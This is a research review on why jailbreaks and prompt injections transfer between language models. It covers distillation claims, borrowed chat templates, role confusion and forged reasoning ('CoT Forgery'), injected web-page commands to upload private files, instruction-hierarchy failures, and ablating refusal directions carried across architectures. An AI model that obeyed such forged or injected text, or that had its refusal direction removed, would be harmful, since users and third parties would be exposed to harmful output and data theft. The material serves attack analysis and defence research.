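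The most detailed accusation came in September 2026, when three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. It calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and says the Chinese government probably knew.

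China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to its own technological strength (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry didn't dispute that companies distil, but described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the US (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run *Global Times*). A US official told Reuters that large-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

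The advisory is more useful here than the earlier accusations because it names specific teacher and student models. It says that Moonshot used GPT-4o data to train Kimi-K2, one of the models in Chang and colleagues' tests. Its claims about Alibaba that carry dates concern late 2025, after the release of Qwen-3, so they can't explain how Qwen-3 behaved in those tests. The advisory's dates also need some caution, because it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025.

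DeepSeek's account and the advisory don't necessarily contradict each other. DeepSeek's statement is about pretraining, while much of what the agencies describe, such as data for supervised fine-tuning, is part of post-training.

#### Models that give the wrong name

Some models name another company as their developer, and people often treat this as evidence of distillation. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) calls the behavior identity confusion. One of its examples is Google's Gemini-Pro, which identified itself as Baidu's Wenxin when asked in Chinese. *Just Ask* (2026) tested 41 models, and 11 named the wrong developer at least once, most often OpenAI.

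A wrong name is weak evidence of distillation, however. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) points out that web text contains other models' outputs, so a model can pick up a false identity without distillation. Public chat logs have the same effect. In one WildChat conversation, the assistant says that OpenAI developed it, and a model trained on the unedited log would learn to say so too.

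The lack of a wrong name is also weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on another model's outputs. Microsoft trained Phi-4 heavily on GPT outputs, but Phi-4 didn't have the highest score on the study's test for identity confusion. A developer can remove the teacher model's name from the training data and keep everything else.

### Borrowed templates

Template designs also spread from one developer to another. Anthropic's "Human:" and the speaker labels in Vicuna's template were ordinary text. OpenAI's ChatML, which Jiang and colleagues date to 2023, marked the start and end of each turn with special tokens and put the role's name after the opening token. As reasoning models and agents came into use, later formats added places for reasoning and tool results.

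The table compares five open models from the transfer tests, all released in 2025, using the templates their developers published.

| Model | Markers around a turn | The model's reasoning | Tool results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | Opening marker, role name, closing marker | Tagged block in the assistant's turn | Tagged block in a user turn |
| Kimi-K2 | Different opening marker for each main role, role name, dividing marker, closing marker | No place in the original release | Own role name after the system's opening marker |
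| Llama-4 | Role name between two markers, closing marker | No separate place | Own role |
| GPT-oss | Opening marker, role name, dividing marker, closing marker | Separate channel in the assistant's role | Own role, named after the tool |
| GLM-4.5 | One marker for each role, no closing marker | Tagged block in the assistant's turn | Own role |

Qwen-3 uses ChatML itself, which came from OpenAI. Kimi-K2's closing marker is identical to ChatML's and its other markers have similar names, which strongly suggests borrowing. Qwen-3 and GLM-4.5 mark reasoning with the same word as DeepSeek-R1, which came out a few months earlier. All five models call the two speakers "user" and "assistant", whereas Gemma-3 calls its own role "model". The shared role names are weaker evidence of borrowing, because two developers could choose them independently or to work with existing software.

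The differences also matter for exploits. Qwen-3's template puts tool results in a turn labelled as the user's, so only the inner tags separate them from a real request. The other four formats give tool results their own label.

A model can apparently recognise a chat format as a conversation even if its developer never adopted that format. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, Llama-3 still refused nearly every request under ChatML but gave harmful answers to half of them when there were no markers. Llama-3 may have seen ChatML during training, or it may respond to any clear division into speakers. Familiarity with a foreign format can preserve refusals as well as help an attacker.

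### What the shared-data explanation predicts

If shared data causes transfer, exploits should transfer more often between models that share more data, even when their templates look different. Models with different templates are the better test because similar templates could produce the same pattern by themselves.

The kind of training data models share should also affect which exploits transfer. Nearly every developer uses similar web text, which could explain why many models respond to labelled dialogue, but not why exploits transfer much more between some pairs than others. Distillation could explain some of those differences, though probably not a shared response to particular markers. A hosted model normally returns its reply as plain text, which the student's developer then puts into its own template, so the student learns the teacher's wording without seeing its markers. Exploits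 that imitate an assistant's wording should therefore transfer well between a teacher and its student, while those that depend on markers should transfer best between models with related templates.

The existing results can't separate these explanations. Kimi-K2's format worked well on GPT-4o in AgentDojo, which is consistent with the advisory's claim about GPT-4o data, but Kimi-K2's template also resembles OpenAI's ChatML. The same ambiguity affects Qwen-3 and Kimi-K2, the pair with the clearest transfer in both directions, because they share a closing marker and may both have learned from OpenAI's outputs.

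If shared data alone explained transfer, it should be roughly equal in both directions between two models. One result fits this badly. On InjecAgent, Llama-4's format helped the attack on Kimi-K2 a great deal, while Kimi-K2's format did worse than plain text on Llama-4. This isn't decisive, because Llama-4's plain-text baseline was unusually high on that benchmark, and Kimi-K2's format did help on AgentDojo.

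Frequent transfer between models known to share little data would be stronger evidence against the shared-data explanation. So would large differences between models trained on the same conversations, since something else in their training would have to explain those differences. Comparing commercial models can't resolve the question while their training data is secret. Researchers can instead train models on chosen data and change one thing at a time, as in the controlled distillation experiment and the comparison of data with training runs discussed later.

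## How does a model decide who is speaking?

Language models seem to identify the speaker mostly by writing style, and only partly by the role tag in front of the text. This is the main finding of *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, in which Ye and colleagues measured how several open-weight models represent the source of a passage. When the tag and the style disagreed, the models' activations mostly followed the style. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion, and argue that untrusted text gains the authority of any role it imitates.

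If they are right, an attacker can imitate a role without knowing the target's markers, which would help explain why some exploits work on unrelated models. But a model can also identify the speaker correctly and still obey the wrong party. Both failures produce the same behaviour, so telling them apart requires measuring what happens inside the model.

### How role probes work

A role probe is a simple classifier that reads a token's activations and estimates which role the model assigns to that token. Real conversations make poor training data for a probe because text after user tags tends to look like questions, while text after reasoning tags looks like analysis. A probe trained on them could score well by learning the style and ignoring the tags.

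Ye and colleagues removed that link by putting the same text in every role. For each model, they took 250 passages of non-conversational text from two pretraining corpora and wrapped a copy of each passage in the model's own tags for each role. A notice about a barbecue class, for example, might appear unchanged as a system message, a user message and the model's reasoning. They ran the model on every copy, recorded the activations for the passage but not for the tags, and trained a probe to predict the role from those activations.

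Every passage appears under every tag, so the probe can't use a passage's words or style to find the right answer. The copies differ only in the tag and its effect on the model's activations on the words that follow, so the probe can learn only from those differences. Position could also have revealed the answer, because many formats put the reasoning before the reply in the same turn, so Ye and colleagues added random filler text to even out the positions.

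For an activation vector $h$, the probe computes the probability of role $r$ as

$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_r \cdot h + b_r}}{\sum_k e^{w_k \cdot h + b_k}}$$

where training sets the vector $w_r$ and the number $b_r$ for each role, and the sum runs over all the roles. A passage's user signal is the average probability of the user role over its tokens. Its reasoning signal is the same average for the reasoning role. (Ye and colleagues call these Userness and CoTness, after "chain of thought".) They accepted a probe only if it could classify both neutral passages it hadn't seen and real conversations with correct tags.

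### One conversation under three sets of tags

Ye and colleagues first tested gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models, on a short conversation about growing tomatoes. They presented it with its correct tags, then with no tags, and then with user tags around all of it. The table shows how strongly the model registered each kind of text as its original role.

| Tags | Reasoning text | Assistant's replies | User's messages |
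|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 96% | 74% |
| None | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| User tags around everything | 85% | 92% | 82% |

Changing the tags made almost no difference. Even inside user tags, the reasoning text had a user signal of only 2%.

The result without tags is surprising because the probe had learned only the effect of tags, so it should have had nothing to detect. Ye and colleagues conclude that tags and style activate the same internal feature, and that style does so more strongly. A more cautious reading is that the probe responds to any effect of style that happens to overlap with the effect of a tag, since it was trained neither to use style nor to ignore it. Ye and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the two are the same only up to overlapping linear projections. Evidence about behaviour is needed to show whether the model acts on that overlap.

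They repeated the test on four models with 200 conversations, using messages written by real people and replies written by the model being tested. This time the wrong tag was the tool tag, as in an attack on an agent.

| Model | User signal, correct user tag | User signal, tool tag | Tool signal, tool tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
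| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The user signal fell by 3 to 12 points under a tool tag. It would have fallen to about zero if tags determined which speaker the model identifies. The assistant's replies were even harder to relabel and kept 85% to 98% of their assistant signal.

The tags still had some effect, since the probes could recover the role from the tag alone on neutral web text. So a tag may decide the role only when the passage has no strong style of its own, unlike a command hidden in a web page, which usually sounds like a user.

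### Forged reasoning without the style

To test whether role confusion affects behaviour, Ye and colleagues used an attack they call CoT Forgery, in which forged reasoning concludes that a request is allowed. They tried it on six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set. The models answered at most 4% of such requests without the forgery. The attack raised this to above 80% on both gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and to between 17% and 52% on three versions of GPT-5.

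Forgeries with absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, almost as often as those with plausible justifications (63%). If the model had been evaluating the passage as a user's argument, the absurd versions should have succeeded much less often.

The style mattered a great deal. Another language model rewrote each forgery in ordinary prose, keeping the argument, and the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Ye and colleagues also changed one feature of the style at a time on gpt-oss-20b:

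| Change to the forgery | Reasoning signal | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| Pronouns | 75% | 58% |
| Most typical two-word phrase | 65% | 42% |
| Five most typical phrases | 60% | 42% |
| Sentence structure | 42% | 26% |
| All of the style | 20% | 10% |

Success fell in step with the reasoning signal. (The 61% at the top is lower than the rate of more than 80% in the main tests of the same model, so the differences between rows are more informative than the rates themselves.)

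These experiments show that style causes the attack to succeed, but not that it does so by changing the perceived speaker. Rewriting a passage can also change other things, such as how confident it sounds or how much it resembles text the model would normally continue.

### Is role confusion the cause?

Ye and colleagues argue that role confusion is the cause, based partly on two dose-response results from gpt-oss-20b. The first pools 626 attempts that used either the forgeries or their plain rewrites. The attack succeeded 9% of the time in the group with the weakest reasoning signal and 90% in the group with the strongest. On average, the forgeries registered as reasoning more strongly than the model's real reasoning did (79% against 68%).

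This gradient is less informative than it looks, because nearly all the forgeries have the style and the rewrites lack it. A signal that only distinguished forgeries from rewrites would also rise with success. Mogford, a professional red-teamer who rebuilt the experiment on a single graphics card, found that the signal stopped predicting success once the style was held fixed.

Mogford also changed the role signal directly, without editing the text, by pushing the activations along the probe's reasoning direction. This barely changed the model's behaviour. At a reasoning signal of about 93%, plain rewrites succeeded 25% of the time and styled forgeries 75%. The method was too weak for this to be strong evidence against role confusion, because even a direction built specifically to increase compliance had almost no effect in the same setup.

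A stronger intervention replaced the activations for a styled forgery with those for its plain rewrite, and success fell from 75% to 25%. But a random change of the same size had the same effect. About 95% of the difference between the styled and plain activations lay outside the probe's role directions, which suggests that something other than perceived role may explain much of the forgery's success. Mogford used only 16 harmful requests and one model, and regards the question as unresolved.

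The second dose-response result is cleaner because the injected command never changes. Ye and colleagues put a command to upload a private file into web pages that an agent was summarising, and varied only the text around it. They used 212 wrappers that claimed different sources or imitated different chat formats. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the weakest user signal to 70% in the group with the strongest. The user signal also predicted success after they controlled for the role each wrapper declared. They estimated that a 10-point increase in user signal went with about 1.8 times the odds of success.

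Commenting online as charlescye, a co-author of the paper agreed with Mogford that the probe's directions measure the role feature downstream and may not be the ones that control it. The co-author also conceded that the rewriting experiment changes many things at once, and put more weight on the web-page experiment, arguing by elimination. The model's response can't have caused the signal, because the signal comes first. A hidden third factor would have to vary with real role tags when the words stay the same, rise when someone falsely declares a role, and also affect compliance. charlescye argues that anything meeting all three conditions is the perceived role or a component of it.

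A wrapper that announces a user's message might also raise compliance by making the command stand out from the page, without changing who seems to be speaking. The signal predicts success among wrappers that declare the same role, which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

An independent test on newer models gives partial support. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) adapted the role probes to Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B and measured how well different internal signals distinguish injections from harmless inputs. They report the chance that a randomly chosen injection scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so guessing gives 0.5.

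| Internal signal | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived role | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Attention drawn away from the user's task | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

The role signal was higher for attacks that worked, as the theory predicts, but the difference was small on Gemma. On both models, attention was a better guide to whether an attack would work. Gupta and Tembey's test may understate what role probes can do, because it measured how much the injected text registered as a system message, whereas Ye and colleagues' agent experiment used the user signal.

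### Position as a sign of authority

For the system role, position seems to matter more than style. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system message about 100 tokens in. On gpt-oss-20b, the only model they tested for this effect, the untagged text at the beginning had a system signal of nearly 100%, while the real system message had 5%.

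Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, had already found a similar shortcut in models' behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 examples in which it had to perform the system message's task on the user's text, even if that text looked like an instruction. The training seemed to work, as the model's resistance to one set of attacks that were not in the training data rose from 10% to 90%.

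But the model had partly learned to recognise types of task. When Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its answers barely changed. Adding swapped examples to the training data helped, but the retrained model still depended on position. In a password-checking task, it ignored the attacker's text every time if the key instruction came first, but its accuracy fell below 50% when a few general sentences came before that instruction.

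Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of position by keeping the words the same and changing only the numbers that encode each token's position. The further these numbers placed the system instruction from the beginning, the less the model treated it as an instruction. The researchers suggest that chat formats give only weak signals of who is speaking, so models use whatever else predicts the role in their training data. Most developers put the system message first, so unrelated models could independently learn to use position to identify it.

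However, position doesn't affect all model families in the same way. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions and varied where each instruction appeared, without changing its wording. The first instruction won 72% to 95% of the time when both were in the same message, but only 23% to 63% when they were in separate messages. A policy at the beginning of the system message lost most of its conflicts with later instructions on every Qwen model, but on gpt-oss it won most of the conflicts in which the model followed either instruction.

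The system role offered surprisingly little protection. In tasks that involved choosing a tool or a file, Laddha and colleagues also sent the policy, with the same label, as an ordinary user message at the start of the conversation. Every model they tested followed the policy more often there than in the real system message, by 6 to 49 points. So even if a model takes early text for a system message, it may not obey it.

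### Misperceiving a role and ignoring it

An agent that carries out a command from a web page may have represented the command as the user's, or it may have correctly represented it as part of the page but given that fact too little weight. Better role tags would help in the first case but not in the second, where the agent already represents the command's source correctly.

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) divides obedience into three steps: finding the relevant instructions, deciding which take priority, and producing a response that follows those. Role confusion would feed the wrong information into the second step, but a model with the right information can still fail at the second or third.

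Most studies of instruction priority measure only the response. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on simple formatting instructions, such as writing in capitals or keeping below a word limit. The models followed a single instruction 75% to 91% of the time. When the system message and the user's message conflicted, the average rate of following the system message ranged from only 10% to 46% across models, and the models rarely mentioned the conflict.

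Newer models do much better on simple conflicts between instructions. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scores above 99% on tests with two levels of priority but only 39.5% on a test with many levels, where the best of ten models reached 42.7%. With many levels, a model could know where each instruction came from and still rank them wrongly.

Perception does explain some of these failures. Ye and colleagues took 160 conflicts between system and user instructions from Geng and colleagues' prompts and measured the ratio between the system and user signals in gpt-oss-20b before it replied. The ratio predicted which side would win with a score of 0.74 on the scale Gupta and Tembey used, compared with 0.59 for prompt length. A score of 0.74 is clearly better than guessing but leaves much of the model's behaviour unexplained.

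Several studies find models that have the relevant information and don't act on it:

- Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, found that conflicts between system and user instructions produced a stronger internal signal of conflict than those involving social cues such as authority or consensus. Yet the model resolved only the social conflicts consistently.
- In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, but its activations encoded which side would win. Changing those activations raised its obedience to the system message from 13% to 53%. The system's instruction must therefore have been available to the model even when it lost. This causal test covered four kinds of conflict on one model.
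- Gupta and Tembey describe a study by Dong and colleagues in which a probe flagged 634 injections that Qwen3-8B had encountered. In 47% of those cases, the model explicitly recognised the risk and still did nothing to protect against it.

A model can recognise an injection without correctly identifying its role, since it can notice suspicious wording anywhere in the text. But the last result is hard to explain by the model mistaking the role alone.

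Role tags can also have a large effect on behaviour. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, nine models had to check a chain of reasoning that contained a known error. When the researchers repeated the wrong claim word for word as a user message, a tool result or a stored memory, the models were often much more likely to point out the error. The most effective role raised the rate by 23 to 93 points in 10 of 12 settings, with little or no reliable effect in the other two. In tests on one model, Qwen2.5-72B, part of the gain came from setting the claim apart with an unlabelled boundary, and the rest came from the role label. Many of the claims were bare lines of arithmetic, which have little style that could counteract the effect of a tag.

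### Why an imitation could work on several models

If a model infers roles from style, an imitation of a role doesn't have to match the model's chat template. People phrase requests to different chatbots in much the same way, whatever role markers the developers use. charlescye suspects that models inherit much of their role behaviour from pretraining, before chat training, and that chat logs in the pretraining data may contribute. That would give unrelated models similar cues, but the role-probe experiments don't test this conjecture.

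Reasoning styles may be converging as well. Ye and colleagues found several model families similar enough that they could use one set of writing samples for most of their forgeries. Their main tests of forged reasoning used only OpenAI's models, but in an appendix they also tested three models from other developers. The attack succeeded 92% of the time on GLM-4.6, 84% on Kimi-K2-Instruct and 74% on MiniMax-M2.

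Ye and colleagues describe this as transfer "without modification". The result is better evidence that one method works on several model families than that one fixed text does, because the method can adapt the text to each target. Kimi-K2-Instruct is also hard to fit to their explanation. Its original template has no place for private reasoning, so it's unclear which trusted role the forgery would have imitated. The model may have learned from other training data to trust text that resembles reasoning, or the forgery may also work in some other way.

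In the web-page experiment, 42 of the 212 wrappers used headers from 14 other models' templates. The wrappers that gave the command its highest user signal on gpt-oss-20b included user headers from Meta's and Google's formats, so another model's markers can change the perceived role even when they appear as ordinary text.

That doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the instructions. A ChatML user header was also among the highest-scoring wrappers, yet in ChatInject, Qwen-3's version of ChatML had no effect on GPT-oss in one of the two benchmarks. Foreign formats often did worse than plain text there, which is hard to explain if anything that resembles a user's turn gains a user's authority. Perhaps unfamiliar markers also make a passage look like a quoted chat log, or like an attack the model has seen before.

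Role confusion therefore predicts that imitations of style will transfer more evenly between model families than imitations of markers. To test this, researchers would need to send the same forged passages, with and without markers, to models from several developers and measure each model's role signals as it processes them. So far, Ye and colleagues have linked role signals to attack success only in gpt-oss-20b. Their probes covered four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and a linear probe can miss information that a model encodes nonlinearly. The method also needs roles that a linear classifier can separate. User and assistant text met this condition in every model they tried, but reasoning text met it less often.

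A shared weakness may also disappear from some models before others. In June 2026, Ye and colleagues wrote that the leading closed models mostly resisted forged reasoning, apparently because they had learned to discount text that doesn't resemble their own reasoning. That October, Edelman and colleagues found that forged user turns still worked on recent closed models from three developers, so resistance to one kind of imitation doesn't necessarily extend to another.

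## Do unrelated models represent conversations and refusals alike?

Separately trained language models encode the meaning of a request in related ways, and several have a similar internal signal that controls refusal. It is much less clear whether they also encode the speakers in a conversation in similar ways, because the main experiments kept the chat format fixed and varied only the request.

Shared representations could explain why exploits transfer even between models with different chat templates. If two models encode requests the same way, wording that disguises a harmful request from one should also disguise it from the other.

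### The convergence hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that neural networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even if they differ in design and training data, or if one processes images and the other text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) lists the causes that researchers have suggested, including scale, similar training data and similar training objectives.

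Two models are hard to compare because the numbers in their activation vectors don't correspond. The hundredth number in one model's vector has nothing to do with the hundredth in the other's, and the vectors may differ in length. Researchers therefore give both models the same texts and check whether texts with similar vectors in one model also have similar vectors in the other.

Mutual nearest-neighbour similarity is one way to do this. For each model, link every text to the few texts whose activation vectors are closest to its own. If $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the sets of links for models A and B, their similarity is the number of links they share divided by the number of different links in total:

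$$\text{sim}(A, B) = \frac{|E_A \cap E_B|}{|E_A \cup E_B|}$$

Suppose there are eight prompts, each with a link to its single nearest neighbour, so that each model has eight links. If five of them are the same in both models, there are 8 + 8 − 5 = 11 different links, and the similarity is 5/11, or about 0.45. Two unrelated models would have only about one link in common. (Some researchers divide by the number of links in one model instead, which would give 5/8, so scores from different studies may not be comparable.)

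Gröger and colleagues showed that several other popular measures make unrelated models look alike. These measures give two unrelated models a higher score when the vectors have more dimensions relative to the number of texts. Larger models usually have vectors with more dimensions, so they can seem to converge just because they are larger. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score.

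To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the texts so that the two models' vectors no longer corresponded, and recalculated the score each time. They counted a similarity as real only if it was higher than nearly all the shuffled scores. Most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items then disappeared. Image and text models still agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on the distances between them. Nearest-neighbour similarity has much less of this bias. With *k* neighbours and *n* texts, two unrelated models share on average a fraction *k*/(*n* − 1) of their neighbours, however long the vectors are. For ten neighbours among 1,001 texts, that is 1%.

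*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that convergence extended beyond close neighbours to the overall arrangement of representations, but weakened as its tests required closer agreement on distances.

A more basic objection is that "similar" can mean many things. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the hypothesis without first specifying which differences between two representations don't count. If we ignore any difference that an invertible linear map could remove, two models will normally match perfectly whenever their vectors have at least as many numbers as there are texts. With vectors of 4,096 numbers and a few hundred prompts, a perfect match would not be evidence that the models are similar. This matters when researchers use such maps to carry a signal from one model to another.

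Similar representations also don't guarantee similar behaviour. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 16 models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems and found that models with similar representations could still reason differently.

### Do similar models share jailbreaks?

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, tested whether similarity between models' representations predicts jailbreak transfer. They used 20 open-weight models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters: seven from Meta's Llama 3 series, seven of Google's Gemma models and six of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, for 10,329 inputs in total, and collected ten replies to each input from every model. For nearly one input in five, the judge's scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest, so a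 single reply would have been unreliable.

They measured similarity on harmless prompts in each model's own chat template. For each prompt, they recorded the activations at the last token of the assistant tag, just before the model begins its reply. They used a layer at the same relative depth in each model because the models have different numbers of layers.

Pairs of models with more similar representations tended to share more jailbreaks. In a talk about the study, Angell (2026) called the correlation loose but said it was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, and that no highly similar pair had low transfer. A jailbreak was also more likely to transfer if it worked strongly on the source model. This second factor matters because neither similarity nor shared training data can by itself explain transfer that is stronger in one direction than the other.

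The correlation may be weaker evidence about unrelated models than it seems, because 57 of the 190 possible pairs consist of two models from the same family. Angell said that pairs from different families had lower similarity. Models in one family usually share a chat template and much of their training data, and developers sometimes train one on another's outputs, all of which could increase both similarity and transfer. If same-family pairs score high on both and the other pairs score low on both, the two will correlate overall even if similarity doesn't predict transfer among the 133 pairs from different families. For unrelated models, the relevant correlation is the one among those 133 pairs. The result on large models has a similar problem, since four of its only 15 pairs are from the same family.

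A different objection came from an audience member at Angell's talk, who said that a model represents harmless prompts almost identically before and after refusal training, but only the later version refuses harmful ones. Angell replied that harmless prompts give a weaker measure of similarity, so finding a correlation with them is a stronger result. That reasonably defends the correlation, but the example still shows that two models can be nearly identical by this measure when only one of them refuses harmful prompts.

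Jailbreaks that gave the model a persona transferred far more often than those that put the request in a cipher. Angell and colleagues suggest that attacks in natural language exploit what models have in common, while ciphers depend on the quirks of each model. A simpler explanation is that a cipher works only on a model that can decode it, and a model with half a billion parameters can do much less than one with 70 billion. In the talk, Angell described a model that misunderstood a request with its vowels removed and gave a harmless answer.

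Format exploits could be of either kind. A passage that sounds like a user's request is natural language, while a foreign marker is more like a cipher because a model must have learned what it means.

### Making two models more alike

Angell and colleagues also increased similarity deliberately, through distillation. For each of three pairs of models from different families, they trained a student model for one pass on a teacher's answers to harmless instructions only. To preserve the student's safety training, they added 5,120 of the student's own refusals to the data.

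Similarity rose in all three pairs. It rose most, from 0.28 to 0.42, with Gemma-2 as the teacher and Qwen2.5-14B as the student. If both models have the same number of links, the share of links they had in common rose from about 44% to about 59%. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. These are large changes, since few pairs in the main study scored above 0.5. Distillation within the Llama-3 family had almost no effect, perhaps because those models were already about as similar as this kind of training could make them.

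Jailbreaks that worked on the student also became more likely to work on the teacher, including both the original jailbreaks and new ones that the researchers optimised against the student. An attacker could therefore use harmless answers from a commercial model to build a better model for testing attacks on the commercial one.

This is good evidence that training on another model's outputs can increase transfer, even if the outputs are all harmless. It's weaker evidence that similar representations are the cause, because distillation also changes a student's wording and behaviour. Similarity levelled off early in training, and transfer didn't closely follow it. Angell and colleagues think this is because they measured similarity at only one layer. Training the same student on a third model's answers would help show whether transfer depends on resembling the teacher in particular.

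The measure of transfer leaves room for another explanation. It averages the success rate on the target over only the jailbreaks that are strong on the source:

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{1}{|A_\tau|} \sum_{p \in A_\tau} \text{success}(p, \text{target}), \qquad A_\tau = \{p : \text{strength}(p, \text{source}) \ge \tau\}$$

The student is the source and the teacher is the target. Because the teacher doesn't change, the average for the original jailbreaks can rise only if a different set of them passes the threshold τ on the student. Suppose 100 pass before the refusals are added, and 40 of those work on the teacher, so transfer is 40%. If the added refusals make the student resist half of those 100, mostly the weaker ones, perhaps 35 of the remaining 50 work on the teacher. Transfer is then 70%, although the student hasn't acquired any of the teacher's weaknesses.

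Similar representations aren't strictly necessary for transfer either. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proves that, in a simple setting, two networks can compute the same function through different representations, so an input that fools one will fool the other. The researchers also jailbroke language models by altering their internal activations directly, but these attacks failed on other models. Each model converts the same text into its own activations, so a change made to one model's activations has no fixed meaning in another's.

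### The refusal direction

Researchers can make a more specific comparison by looking at refusal, because they know of an internal signal that controls it. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in activation space largely controls refusal in several open-weight chat models. To find it, take the average activation over a set of harmful prompts, subtract the average over harmless ones, and scale the result to length 1:

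$$u = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

Removing this direction means subtracting the part of each activation that lies along *u*. For example, if *u* is (1, 0), an activation of (2.5, 0.4) becomes (0, 0.4). With *u* removed, the model answers many harmful requests it would have refused. Adding a multiple of *u* makes it refuse even harmless requests. Later research found that refusal involves several directions, so *u* is probably the main part of a larger structure.

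Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, asked whether models with very different designs share this direction. Most language models are transformers, which use an operation called attention to let each token draw on all the earlier ones. Falcon-Mamba is a state-space model, which keeps a running summary of the text and updates it at each token. RWKV-6 also keeps a running summary but uses a different mechanism, and Zamba2 combines attention with state-space layers.

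One model's refusal direction is useless in another without some kind of translation. Before any mapping, Bosco and Srinivasan found the source's and target's directions to be nearly perpendicular. They then ran the same harmful and harmless prompts through both models and looked for the rotation $R$ that brings the source's activations as close as possible to the target's:

$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert R X_s - X_t \rVert$$

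The matrices $X_s$ and $X_t$ hold the source's and target's activations, with one column per prompt. A rotation turns the whole space without changing any distances. Bosco and Srinivasan rotated the source's refusal direction into the target's space, removed it there and measured how often the target answered harmful requests. As a control, they did the same with a random direction made perpendicular to the target's own refusal direction.

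| Target | Source | Nothing removed | Rotated refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | Llama-3.1-8B | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba | Mistral-7B | 10.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
| RWKV-6 | Llama-3.1-8B | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, state-space layers | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention layers | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

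On Falcon-Mamba, removing the rotated directions worked about as well as removing the model's own, which gave a rate of 41.5%. The result for RWKV-6 is weaker because removing a random direction produced more than half the increase. In another test on RWKV-6, pushing the activations in a random direction raised attack success from 47.5% to 82.5%, so the model's refusals seem easy to disrupt. The effect on Zamba2's attention layers was too small to be conclusive.

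The figures for RWKV-6 also depend heavily on the judge. Checking only for refusal phrases near the start of each reply gave a success rate of 28.3% for the rotated direction and 0.7% for the random one. Many replies began with an apology and then complied, and Llama Guard, the judge used for the table, classified these as harmful.

The rotation worked only after Bosco and Srinivasan rescaled the activations so that every number in the vectors varied by a similar amount. Without this step, the rotated direction from Mistral had a cosine of only 0.35 with Falcon-Mamba's own, and removing it barely changed Falcon-Mamba's behaviour. The rotation also worked convincingly only from transformers into the other models. From Falcon-Mamba into Mistral, it produced mostly incoherent text. A more flexible linear map worked both ways for three pairs of models.

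Where they measured the direction also mattered. Each layer of these models computes a new vector and adds it to a running total. Directions estimated from the new vectors reliably controlled refusal, but those estimated from the running total usually made the output incoherent at the strengths tested.

### What the rotation shows

Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that different architectures share a single representation of refusal. They argue that a rotation, unlike a more flexible map, cannot create a refusal direction in the target model. But a rotation can turn any one direction into any other, and they fitted theirs on both harmful and harmless prompts, which differ mainly in harmfulness. The best rotation will therefore tend to line up that difference in the two models, even if their representations have little else in common.

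Their controls only partly address this problem. In one, they fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts and used it to carry a detector of harmful prompts from one model to the other. The detector's score fell from 1.00 to 0.33 (guessing would score 0.5). But if the mismatching paired harmful prompts with harmless ones, it would also have destroyed the main difference between the groups. Shuffling the prompts only within each group would be a stricter control.

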